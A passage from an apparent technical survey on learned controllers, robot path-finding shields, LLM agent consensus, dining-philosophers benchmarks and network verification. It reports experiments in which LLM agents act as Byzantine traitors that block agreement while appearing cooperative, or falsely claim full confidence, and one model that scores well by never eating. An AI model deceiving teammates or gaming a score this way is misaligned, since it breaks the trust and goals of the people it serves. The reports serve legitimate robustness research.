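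The size of the gap a tester finds also depends on the search method. With the same budget, LENS found gaps 50% to 1,000% larger than a version without the freezing step. A tester who had only the simpler version would have badly underestimated the gap.

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran LENS on demand pinning, a hand-written method that sends small demands along their shortest paths and optimises the rest. An existing tool, MetaOpt, uses a mathematical model of this method to compute its worst-case gap and prove that no larger gap exists for the allowed demands. An operator who uses demand pinning can therefore plan spare capacity for a known maximum loss. LENS eventually found a gap of the same size without using the model. MetaOpt cannot represent Teal's combination of a neural network and repeated repairs, and it is impractical to describe a language model with billions of parameters in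 the form MetaOpt needs, so operators know only the largest losses found so far for Teal and LMTE.

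## Experiments with learned robot coordination

The grid problem that PIBT addresses is called *multi-agent path finding* (MAPF). Each robot has its own goal cell, and a run succeeds if all the robots are on their goals at the same time before a step limit. Researchers usually report the share of runs that succeed. In the lifelong version, a robot that reaches its goal gets a new one, and researchers measure how many goals the fleet reaches per step.

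A central planner that knows every robot's position can compute good routes, but finding the best ones is NP-hard. With a learned policy, each robot chooses its move based on what is nearby, so the computation per robot does not grow with the size of the fleet.

### Policies that copy a planner

MAPF-GPT is a neural network trained to copy about a billion individual decisions by LaCAM*, an improved version of the LaCAM planner. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025) describes each robot's input as an 11-by-11 window of cells, with the path length from each cell to the robot's goal and the positions, goals and recent moves of nearby robots. The network outputs a probability for each of the five possible actions. The robots exchange no messages, and nothing in the network prevents two of them from choosing the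 same cell.

A policy trained this way can drift into situations that the planner would have avoided and that are missing from its training examples. Andreychuk and colleagues run the trained policy and, at regular intervals, use a fast planner to estimate how long finishing would take from there. If the estimate rises sharply between two checkpoints, the policy has made the situation worse. They then use a more accurate planner to solve the problem from the earlier checkpoint and add its moves to the training data. With this method, a network with 2 million parameters matched an earlier one with 85 million.

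In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) add communication with LC-MAPF, which lets each robot exchange messages with up to 12 neighbours in four rounds per time step. The messages are lists of numbers with no prescribed meaning, and training adjusts them so that the robots receiving them copy the planner more accurately.

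The researchers tested communication failures by randomly replacing messages with noise. With up to 32 robots, every run succeeded even when half the messages were noise. With 64 robots, success fell from 98% to 77%, and the number of attempted collisions per run rose from 219 to 821. These results do not establish a fault threshold, because a Byzantine robot could send numbers chosen to cause a collision, and random noise is unlikely to produce those numbers.

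### Why separate choices collide

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor with one side cell where either can step aside. If one goes and the other waits, they can pass. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, nothing changes. When robot 1 goes with probability p and robot 2 with probability q, independently of each other, the probability of a valid outcome is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If the training data contains both solutions equally often, accurate copying gives p = q = ½, and the probability of a valid outcome is only ½. Each robot has learned its own part correctly, but because the robots choose randomly and independently, they can combine halves of different solutions.

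Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, prove a general version. They measure how far the robots' joint behaviour is from the planner's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For policies that choose separately, the smallest achievable divergence is

TC(A | X) + Σᵤ I(Aᵤ; X₋ᵤ | Xᵤ).

The first term measures how strongly the planner's actions for different robots depend on each other once all the information X is known. The second adds up what each robot misses because it has only its own information Xᵤ. More training cannot reduce either term. Communication can reduce the second, but the first remains as long as the robots make their final random choices separately. In the corridor, the first term is log 2.

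The theorem concerns copying the planner's whole distribution, which is more than safety requires. If the eastbound robot always goes first, then p = 1 and q = 0, and the robots never collide. PIBT uses priorities to decide which robot goes first.

In Decentralized Master-Mind (DMM), the robots instead exchange their tentative choices. Each robot starts with a random preference among the five actions and sends it to its neighbours. In each round, the network uses the incoming preferences to draw a vote for one action, and the robot moves its own preference a quarter of the way towards that vote. After the last round, the robot takes the action it prefers most. The random starting preferences break the tie, and the later rounds let the neighbours adapt.

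In the corridor, DMM chose a valid combination 94.8% of the time with the four rounds used in training, and 99.9% with twelve. Three earlier designs, including LC-MAPF, stayed at about 50%. DMM's result depended on often substituting the planner's action for the network's vote during training. When the researchers phased out this substitution completely, DMM also fell to 50%. They acknowledge that DMM has no hard rule preventing collisions, so even the 99.9% is a measured rate rather than a guarantee. DMM also assumes that each round's messages arrive before the next round starts.

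### Freezing and CS-PIBT

Raw outputs can conflict, so every experiment needs a rule for handling conflicts. The simplest shield *freezes* robots by replacing a colliding move with a wait. If that wait blocks another robot, the second robot waits too. In the worst case no robot moves, so freezing always prevents collisions on the grid.

*CS-PIBT*, short for collision shielding with PIBT, uses more of the network's output. Each robot ranks its five actions, either by probability or by drawing them at random in proportion to their probabilities. PIBT then goes through the robots in order of priority and gives each one its highest-ranked action that is still possible. Ordinary PIBT differs only in that robots rank cells by distance to the goal.

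On a grid with cells A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them, robot 1 starts at A with its goal at C, and robot 2 starts at C with its goal at A. If a deterministic network ranks cells by their distance to the goal, both robots rank B first. If the shield freezes both, their observations do not change, so the network chooses the same moves forever. If it freezes only robot 2, robot 1 moves to B. Each robot's first choice is then the cell the other occupies, so the shield freezes both from then on.

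With CS-PIBT, robot 1 takes B while robot 2 waits. Robot 1 then claims C, which forces robot 2 to choose immediately. Robot 2 cannot swap into B, so it moves down to F and continues around the bottom row.

Suppose instead that the robots have learned in training to both back away when they stand face to face. Robot 1 still has the higher priority.

| Step | Ranking by distance: robots 1 and 2 | Backing away: robots 1 and 2 |
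|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and C | A and C |
| 1 | B and C | B and C |
| 2 | C and F | A and F |
| 3 | C and E | B and C |
| 4 | C and D | A and F |
| 5 | C and A | B and C |

In the last column, the robots alternate between the same two arrangements forever and never arrive. They don't collide, because PIBT's checks on reserved cells and swaps work for any ranking. Every pair of adjacent cells lies on a cycle, as PIBT's arrival proof requires, and robot 1 gets its first choice at every step. But the proof also requires that first choice to bring the highest-priority robot closer to its goal, and training doesn't ensure this.

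Random rankings can break the loop. If robot 1 ranks C first on one in ten of its visits to B, it reaches C after about 20 steps on average. More generally, on a map that meets the cycle condition, each robot eventually reaches its goal with probability 1 if every move always has at least some fixed positive probability of being ranked first. The argument is the same as for Ben-Or's coin flips, but the bound it gives can be useless in practice. If the right move ranks first only one time in ten, the chance of making 18 such moves in a row, enough to cross a 10-by-10 grid, is 1 in 10¹⁸.

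CS-PIBT also makes the system less decentralised. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (Veerapaneni, Jakobsson et al., 2024) describes PIBT as decentralised in theory, because only robots in conflict need to communicate, but the LC-MAPF and DMM papers call the shield centralised. The difference matters most in a crowd, where one robot's move can displace a long chain of others in a single time step. If a message about a reserved cell is lost, two robots might enter it.

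### How much of the success comes from the shield

Veerapaneni and colleagues tested the same trained networks with both shields. With freezing, the networks performed poorly on most maps, even after training on more than 700,000 examples. With CS-PIBT, a network trained for four minutes on a small fraction of that data far outperformed an earlier learned policy that took 20 hours to train. On some maps it also solved problems with more robots than the planner it learned from could handle.

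The learned policy's success with CS-PIBT closely tracked that of ordinary PIBT, which involves no learning, and its routes were longer. A network that learned only to rank cells by distance would reproduce PIBT exactly. Veerapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend that every paper using CS-PIBT also report results for PIBT alone.

*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026) compares ten policies on the same 2,800 problems, with a limit of 128 steps. The policies include MAGAT and HMAGAT, which are networks that pass messages between nearby robots, MAPF-GPT-DDG, which is the improved version of MAPF-GPT, and ReCAT, which is Suzuki and Okumura's own design. The runs without CS-PIBT presumably used freezing, which the paper describes as the earlier practice.

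| Policy | Success with CS-PIBT (%) | Success without CS-PIBT (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT | 80.1 | 37.4 | 43 |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 80.2 | 55.0 | 25 |
| MAGAT, small | 78.4 | 62.4 | 16 |
| ReCAT, small | 81.4 | 69.5 | 12 |
| ReCAT, large | 94.9 | 85.6 | 9 |

With CS-PIBT, HMAGAT and MAPF-GPT-DDG look equally good. Without it, they are 18 points apart.

Vyaltsev and colleagues left CS-PIBT out of the main comparison in their LC-MAPF paper because it changes the robots' actions and can make a policy look better than it is. When they added it, most results improved, but the largest version of MAPF-GPT did worse on mazes with few robots. MAPF-GPT's input includes each robot's recent moves, so a shield that overrides those moves may create histories that never occurred in training.

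Even in results "without a shield", the simulator freezes robots whose moves would collide. On a warehouse map with 32 robots, LC-MAPF succeeded in every run, with an average of 5 attempted collisions per run. With 192 robots, it succeeded in 94% of runs, with an average of 1,175 attempted collisions per run. A run can therefore count as a success even if the network chose unsafe moves, because the simulator cancelled them and the robots still arrived.

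The same group tried LC-MAPF on three wheeled robots in a plywood maze. In each step, the robots turned, waited until all of them faced the right way, and then drove forward together. The researchers removed the other robots from each robot's local obstacle map so that its navigation software would not depart from the plan to avoid them. They report that the robots coordinated and reached their goals. But this set-up relies on the planned moves being free of conflicts, which the network does not guarantee.

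DMM is the best evidence that learning adds something beyond the shield. Vyaltsev and colleagues ran DMM and ordinary PIBT in the same large mazes, with 131,072 to 1,048,576 robots. Both used the same conflict resolution, so the main difference was how the robots ranked their moves. DMM got every robot to its goal in all 16 runs. PIBT finished none of them within 32,768 steps, although 89 to 99% of its robots were on their goals at the end. This is consistent with PIBT's proof, which does not cover dead ends or guarantee that all robots will be on their goals at once. The largest DMM runs averaged more than four hours on four powerful graphics processors.

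DMM also solved 1,598 of 1,600 problems on a standard benchmark, using CS-PIBT and an additional rule called Repeat-State Escape. If the next arrangement of robots has already occurred, this rule forbids one robot's move and requires a different arrangement. In the six-cell example, it would stop the robots from repeating their two arrangements. HMAGAT solved 1,556 problems without the rule and 1,576 with it, which suggests that some of its failures were such loops. The rule did not help DMM, which solved 1,599 without it when it drew its votes at random. The rule requires a record of every robot's position at every step, and there is no proof that robots using it will arrive.

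### Deadlocks in learned and hand-written rules

Once collisions are ruled out, most of the remaining failures are robots not reaching their goals. Veerapaneni and colleagues most often saw a robot sitting on its goal and blocking another robot's path, with the robots moving back and forth in place. The mistake may have happened much earlier, when the blocking robot entered its goal too soon. A planner that considers whole routes can make that robot wait elsewhere. The researchers tried giving the network the other robots' goals as input and training it further on its own failures, but neither helped much. They also found robots stuck in crowds at bottlenecks.

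Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMDR*, tried to repair such failures while the robots were running. A language model examines four steps of the robots' predicted movements and looks for groups that are standing still or wandering. It then either picks a leader for the group or tells the robots to spread out, and PIBT turns these priorities into moves for the next 16 steps. On a warehouse map with 64 robots, this raised the success rates of three learned policies:

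- DHC: from 1% to 83%.
- DCC: from 14% to 74%.
- A basic version of EPH: from 6% to 68%.

Seo and colleagues conclude that many failures of learned policies are deadlocks. The size of the improvement supports this, but some of it may come from PIBT itself, because all the robots' moves pass through PIBT during a repair. The method also does not guarantee that a deadlock will be resolved, since the language model can miss it, and the repair ends after 16 steps whether or not it has worked.

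Hand-written PIBT also deadlocks on maps that do not meet its cycle condition. In *Online Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran it for 10,000 steps on a maze, a video game map and a map with random obstacles. Their version had an extra rule to help robots swap places, which made deadlocks less likely but did not eliminate them.

In a warehouse that runs all day, even an unlikely deadlock has many chances to occur. Many tests of learned policies last only 128 or 256 steps, which is too short to measure that risk.

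Zang and colleagues also trained a small network to help PIBT avoid congestion. The network assigns a cost to each move between cells, and PIBT ranks moves by total cost to the goal instead of by distance. With 600 robots in a warehouse, this raised throughput from 3.18 to 8.66 goals per step, while fixed costs optimised in advance raised it to 6.42. This kind of guidance also reduced deadlocks somewhat on the random map but made no clear difference on the other two maps.

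PIBT's arrival proof still holds with fixed costs, provided that every cost is positive and the map meets the cycle condition. The highest-priority robot always moves along a lowest-cost path, so its remaining cost falls at every step until it arrives. This argument fails if the network keeps updating the costs, as it does here every 20 steps. An update can make the route behind the robot cost less than the route ahead, and a later update can reverse that, so the robot may move back and forth without arriving.

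### Completeness through search

LaCAM, a descendant of which was used to train MAPF-GPT, has a stronger guarantee than PIBT because it can backtrack. It searches through arrangements of all the robots and uses PIBT to generate each next arrangement. If PIBT produces nothing new, LaCAM returns to an earlier arrangement and adds a constraint, such as requiring robot 1 to move to C, so that PIBT generates a different one. As Pertzovsky and colleagues explain, these constraints ensure that the search can eventually reach every possible arrangement. LaCAM therefore finds a solution if one exists.

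The same argument should hold if a learned policy ranks the moves, because the ranking affects only the order in which the search tries them. In the six-cell example, the search would soon force robot 1 to move from B to C, however highly the network ranked backing away.

This guarantee requires one computer to have the map and every robot's position and goal, and to send each robot its route. Veerapaneni and colleagues note that such communication can be a bottleneck in real warehouses. The search also normally finishes before the robots start to move, so a robot that breaks down or falls behind can invalidate the plan.

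Completeness guarantees that a search will eventually succeed, but an operator also needs it to succeed before the robots have to move. The worst-case computing time is enormous, since fifty robots on a 10-by-10 grid have about 3 × 10⁹³ possible arrangements. In practice, PIBT's proposals are usually good enough that the search examines very few of these arrangements. Veerapaneni and colleagues cite earlier results in which LaCAM* solved every problem on their test maps in under a minute. In the DMM benchmark, which used the largest available number of robots on each of 32 maps, a newer planner based on LaCAM solved 1,569 of 1,600 problems within ten minutes. DMM solved more, though its limit was 5,000 steps rather than a fixed time.

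### Learned barrier functions

Robots that move freely through space have no cells to reserve, so their safety argument uses a barrier function h, which must never fall below zero. Zhang and colleagues train such a function in *GCBF+*.

The barrier function is a graph neural network. For robot i, it takes the robot's state and what its sensors detect within a fixed radius, and returns a number hᵢ. A second network uses the same kind of information to choose the robot's command. Every robot runs copies of the same two networks, so adding a robot requires no new ones.

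By the theorem, no robot ever leaves its safe set if the function is a valid barrier and the robots' commands together keep the rate of change of each hᵢ at or above −α(hᵢ). This holds for any number of robots, because each condition involves only one robot and its neighbourhood. However, neighbours come and go, and if hᵢ jumped whenever another robot came into range, it could drop below zero without ever violating the limit on its rate of change. The network therefore gives a neighbour no weight at the edge of the sensing radius and increases the weight smoothly as the neighbour approaches.

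Training produces only a candidate barrier function h. The software simulates robots, samples states, and penalises the networks when h is too low in a safe state, is too high in an unsafe state, or falls too fast. It also trains the command network to output commands close to ones that satisfy the barrier condition and move the robot towards its goal.

A low training loss does not guarantee that the theorem applies, because the loss is an average over sampled states and the theorem requires its condition to hold in every relevant state. By the rule of three, a million independent samples without an error are compatible with errors in about three states per million. If one of those states lies on the boundary, where h = 0, and h is falling there, the robots can cross into the unsafe region.

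GCBF+ still performed well in tests. Zhang and colleagues simulated up to 1,024 robots, far more than in training. With realistic drone dynamics, GCBF+ outperformed the best hand-designed barrier method by up to 20% in groups of up to 256 robots, and leading reinforcement-learning methods by up to 40% with 1,024. They also flew a swarm of small Crazyflie drones, which swapped positions and docked on a moving target without colliding. These experiments measure how often the robots stayed safe in the situations tested. Robots can still block one another, as they can with hand-designed barriers.

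Other researchers check a trained barrier function over a whole region of states. In *SEEV*, Hongchao Zhang, Zhizhen Qin and colleagues (2024) use ReLU networks, which divide the state space into pieces where the function is linear. Their program finds the pieces that meet the boundary h = 0 and checks the safety condition on each one. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the size of the network, so they add a term to the training loss that keeps the number near the boundary small.

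GCBF+ would be harder to check because its network weighs a changing set of neighbours instead of computing a simple piecewise-linear function, and the combined state of one drone and several neighbours has dozens of variables. But the theorem applies to each neighbourhood separately, so verifying the barrier and the controller for every possible neighbourhood would cover a fleet of any size, provided the drones move and sense as the model assumes.

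## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents don't choose from a short list of moves that a shield could check, and they often coordinate by discussion alone. Several research groups have tested how well these agents reach agreement, share a resource or divide a job, mostly using textbook problems from distributed computing. Most of these problems already have fixed, provably correct protocols, which provide a clear standard for comparison.

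### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50 and told the group to settle on one number. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short public justification, and the simulator delivered both to all the others. Each agent then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

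A game counts as *valid consensus* if it stops with all honest agents on the same number and at least one honest agent started with that number. The researchers first ran 600 games without faulty agents, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (8 and 14 billion parameters).

| Games without faulty agents | Valid consensus (%) |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4 |
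| Groups of 4 | 46.6 |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible traitors | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt describes all agents as honest | 75.4 |

Most of the failures were timeouts. Berdoz and colleagues call this a loss of liveness, although a timeout shows only that the agents missed a deadline. The instructions help explain the timeouts, because they tell agents to vote to stop only when the honest agents all seem to be proposing the same number. An agent that sees any disagreement should therefore vote to continue, which protects agreement but makes timeouts more likely. Agreeing on a number is also harder than it looks when all numbers are equally good. If one agent holds 10, another holds 40, and each adopts the other's number, they still disagree.

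Mentioning traitors in the prompt lowered success even though there were none. One likely reason is that agents can't tell whether a single dissenter is honest, in which case they should wait for it, or a traitor, in which case they should stop without it. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since one rule requires all agents to propose the same number while another requires this only of the honest ones.

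Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, but the simulator made them send the same message to everyone and did not let them impersonate other agents or block messages. Even one such agent made the success rate collapse, again mainly because runs timed out. Agreement on an invalid number remained rare.

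The voting rule accounts for part of this. With three traitors there are 11 agents, so stopping takes eight votes. If the traitors vote to continue, the game stops only if all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. The same is true with four traitors.

### The same game in a few lines of code

When no agents are faulty, FloodSet solves this game in one round for any group size, and it takes only a few lines of code.

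A fixed program also guarantees agreement against the restricted traitors. Because a traitor must send the same message to everyone, all honest agents receive the same list of numbers, and any fixed rule for choosing from the list gives them the same result. The one-third bound does not apply because it depends on traitors sending different messages to different agents. If there are at most t traitors and they are a minority, the agents can also discard the t lowest and t highest numbers before choosing, which keeps the result between the lowest and highest honest numbers.

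But no protocol can guarantee the stricter condition that an honest agent started with the chosen number. Suppose nine agents each propose a different number, and one of them is a traitor that follows the rules. Nothing distinguishes the traitor's number from the others, so any protocol that picks one of the nine might pick it.

### Repeats with other models

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The game had 15 honest agents and no stop vote, and agreement on any number counted as success. In one set of ten runs per condition, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs without traitors, 10% with two traitors and 30% with four. Classical protocols can tolerate up to seven traitors in a group like this.

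The researchers then added a program that deletes the highest and lowest proposals before the agents read them. With this filter, the agents agreed in all ten runs with two traitors and all ten with four, though ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The filter worked with more traitors than the classical bound allows because these traitors proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer traitor could propose numbers inside the honest range. The classical proof does not cover the result, because it requires a fixed rule for choosing each agent's next number, and here a language model still chooses it.

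The closest experiment to a repeat with a frontier model is in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), which uses a different game. Each of 36 agents chooses red or blue, and they earn money only if they all choose the same colour within 50 rounds. Half of them earn slightly more if that colour is red, and half if it is blue. Each agent observes only its neighbours' choices. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 games (72%). Teams of older open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games (8%), even though some of their games let every message reach the whole network, which helped them most.

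Model quality matters, but it did not eliminate failures. In one network, the 36 agents formed nine tightly connected groups of four with few links between groups. When the agents could not send messages, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games on this network. Its agents tended to follow the majority of their neighbours, so once a group agreed, its members had no reason to switch, even if the next group had chosen the other colour. Most games that had not reached agreement by round 30 were stuck.

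A rule fixed in advance, such as "everyone chooses red", would succeed in the first round of every game, on any network and without messages. It would also always favour the agents who prefer red, and the people who set the rule would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Larger groups

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested leading models of early 2025 on five classic problems. Each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network, and a run counted as solved only if every agent's final answer was right. These are the best results for any model in groups of 4 to 16:

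| Problem | What the agents must do | Best success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All give the same answer, 0 or 1 | 100 |
| Leader election | Choose exactly one leader | 100 |
| Matching | Form pairs of neighbours until no more are possible | 75 |
| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | 73 |
| Colouring | Choose groups so that no two neighbours share one | 62 |

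The perfect consensus score in AgentsNet does not contradict the results of Berdoz and colleagues. The agents in AgentsNet had no starting values, so either answer was valid, and a team whose members all answered 1 by default would pass. Berdoz's agents had up to 51 numbers to choose from and also had to decide when to stop.

Grötschla and colleagues then tested one cheaper model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in networks of up to 100 agents. Success fell steadily with size and was close to zero on all five problems at 100 agents. Some decline is expected when one mistake spoils a run. If each agent independently had a 98% chance of doing its part correctly, 16 agents would succeed 72% of the time and 100 agents only 13%. Transcripts from the smaller groups also show coordination failures. Some agents settled on a common strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy without telling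 their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including false claims about the network.

A fixed protocol would have solved all of the 100-agent problems. The agents had 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of links separating any two agents. If every agent forwards everything it has received, each has a complete map of the network after D rounds. They can then all run the same deterministic algorithm on that map and carry out their own parts of the solution. This works for any number of agents, provided that none fails and all messages arrive on time. However, the protocol could not be used to pick a good leader unless someone had first defined a numerical score for comparing the agents' suitability.

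### Five philosophers and five forks

Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem is the textbook example of deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used five copies of the same model as the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher can take a fork, release its forks or wait. A philosopher with two forks eats and puts both down. The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock when the philosophers could not exchange messages.

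| Model | All act at once (%) | Taking turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 0 |
| Random moves | 13 | 0 |

When all the philosophers acted at once, those moving at random deadlocked less often than those controlled by any of the models, although with 20 to 30 runs per model, the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Copies of one model with the same prompt and similar observations are likely to make the same move, and if all five pick up the fork on the same side, they deadlock. Philosophers moving at random are less likely to all make the same move.

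The benchmark defines deadlock broadly. It records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher has two, even though a philosopher could still release a fork at the next step. It also counts runs that reach the 30-step limit before everyone has eaten enough. When agents took turns, Claude Opus 4.5's failures were mostly of this second kind, with agents waiting too often and not releasing their forks.

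Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

- One round of messages before each step left the rate almost unchanged, at 87%.
- Three rounds of messages produced no deadlocks in 20 runs, but needed four to five times as many calls to the model.
- Ten philosophers instead of five reduced the rate to 10%.
- A prompt that told even-numbered philosophers to take their right fork first, and odd-numbered ones their left, produced no deadlocks in 20 runs. It also led to more meals than the three rounds of messages did.

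The last of these is a classical protocol written into a prompt. A program that follows it cannot deadlock. In a deadlock, each of the five philosophers would hold exactly one fork, but philosophers 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, so while one holds it, the other has none. A language model may not follow the protocol, however, and 20 runs without a deadlock are compatible with a deadlock rate of up to 14%. In the runs with three rounds of messages, agents made the move they had announced only 76% of the time.

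The rule does not guarantee that every philosopher eats. DPBench gives a contested fork to the lower-numbered philosopher, so philosopher 0 could get the fork it shares with philosopher 1 every time. Preventing this requires another rule, such as a queue for each fork.

In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, the same researchers (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested later models in a version where philosophers took turns in random order and had only five turns each. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The rules differ too much from DPBench's for these results to show whether newer models have improved.

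In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining-philosophers experiments, Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of runs, but none of its philosophers ever ate. Philosophers can avoid deadlock by never picking up a fork, and the scoring formula would have rewarded this because it gave 1 point for avoiding deadlock and at most 0.5 for meals. Mistral scored 0.83, just behind the top score of 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this score, after which it deadlocked slightly more often and ate less, but a single training run of 16 steps is weak evidence about training in general.

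### Dividing up a programming job

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of up to five agents on programming jobs. Each team used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each job consisted of 20 small functions, some of which depended on others. In one version, a program assigned each function to an agent in advance. In the other, the agents claimed functions themselves and coordinated by message.

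| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Self-organised |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests during a run | 4 | 19 |
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. These figures leave out some of the worst runs, because the researchers repeated any run that did not finish within the round limit, up to two more times, and excluded it if it still did not finish. Only self-organised teams needed repeats, 91 in total, 60 of them with GPT-5.2.

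Three kinds of conflict contributed to the failed tests in self-organised teams:

- Two or more agents worked on the same file at the same time.
- An agent replaced a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.
- An agent tried to write a function before the functions it depended on were ready.

In one run, three agents all claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. In a different run, an agent wrote its own name next to task 5, then sent the same message 13 rounds in a row to report that it was still blocked on that task.

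The teams had a file lock, which refuses an edit while another agent is writing to the same file. The lock guarantees that two writes never overlap, but an agent can still replace the file a moment later. Exclusive ownership would prevent agents from overwriting a teammate's work, whatever they say to each other, because the program gives each function exactly one owner and rejects edits from anyone else. The teams with assigned work came close to this, but they relied on an instruction not to claim other agents' tasks. The drawback of fixed ownership is that everyone may have to wait for a slow agent, whereas a self-organised team can pick up that agent's unfinished work.

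Ownership rules cannot guarantee that a function is correct. Teams with assigned work still had a median of four failed tests, and the system accepted a function as finished when an agent declared it so.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents kept working well with six malicious members. This appears to contradict the theory, since the classical bound allows only two malicious members in a group of that size.

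The experiment used a weak definition of "malicious". The honest agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the malicious ones on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. In the published prompts, both kinds of agent are told to solve the problem, and neither is told to lie. The ten mathematics questions were ones the weaker model was more likely to get wrong.

If the six supposedly malicious agents had always given wrong answers, at most one of the seven answers, or 14%, could have been right before the agents exchanged any messages. In fact, 63 to 71% were right, so most of those six agents had solved the problem correctly.

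The task and the measure of success also differ from those in the theorem, so the results do not contradict it. A general who receives conflicting reports of an order cannot work out by reasoning whether the commander said "attack" or "retreat", but an agent can calculate the answer to a mathematics question. If every honest agent can do this reliably, they can ignore all messages and still agree, however many traitors there are. With six traitors out of seven, there is only one honest agent, so agreement among the honest agents is automatic. Zheng and colleagues instead measured how many of all seven agents ended up with the right answer. All seven can be right only if the malicious agents change their answers, which a Byzantine process need not do.

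Agents' ability to solve a question alone does not explain every result. On a second set of questions, which sound dangerous but are harmless, discussion raised the share of acceptable answers from 27% to 74% when all the agents could communicate directly. The weaker agents apparently recognised a teammate's good answer even when they had not produced one themselves. This is an advantage of language models over fixed protocols, but it depends on the weaker agents adopting their teammates' better answers.

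Zheng and colleagues built a voting scheme on this ability. Each agent states its confidence and adopts any neighbour's answer that comes with higher confidence. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In a second version, a trained classifier estimates confidence from the model's internal activations. This version was tested on groups of seven in which six weak agents started with wrong answers. When all the agents could communicate directly with one another, all seven reached the right answer on all ten mathematics questions. Both versions assume that agents report confidence honestly.

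*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the first version without that assumption. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On commonsense questions, with all agents connected, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% before discussion to 14.3% after it. The strong agents ran on GPT-5, but a capable model did not prevent the drop, because the scheme's rule was to defer to the most confident answer.

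With seven agents and at most two traitors, a classical protocol would guarantee agreement among the honest agents, but the answer they agree on could be wrong. Lee and colleagues instead have each agent score its neighbours' answers and discard some of the lowest-scoring ones. With this method, accuracy in the same test stayed at 69.5%. They prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, provided the network has enough links and each agent has a limited number of faulty neighbours. But the scores come from a language model, so an agent can still keep a wrong answer that is persuasive.

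## Formal verification of trained network controllers

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, and if it is small enough, a program can prove what it outputs for every input in a chosen range. According to Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, controllers for computer networks suit this method better than most learned policies because their neural networks are fairly small and their inputs are quantities such as latency and packet loss. Inputs like these let an engineer write a rule such as "do not slow down while every packet arrives on time". Writing such a rule about the pixels of a camera image is much harder.

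### Two neurons and a range of inputs

Most verified controllers consist of *ReLU* neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, so ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Take a toy congestion controller whose only input x is the share of the link that is free, from 0 to 1. Its output y is the change in the sending rate:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- y = h₁ − h₂

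The rule to prove is that the controller never slows down, so y ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1.

*Interval propagation* passes the whole input range through the network at once. If x lies in [0, 1], then h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.5], so y must lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method doesn't account for both neurons reading the same input. An output of −0.5 would need h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, which would require x to be 0 and 1 at the same time. Because the bounds include such impossible outputs, the method can't confirm the rule.

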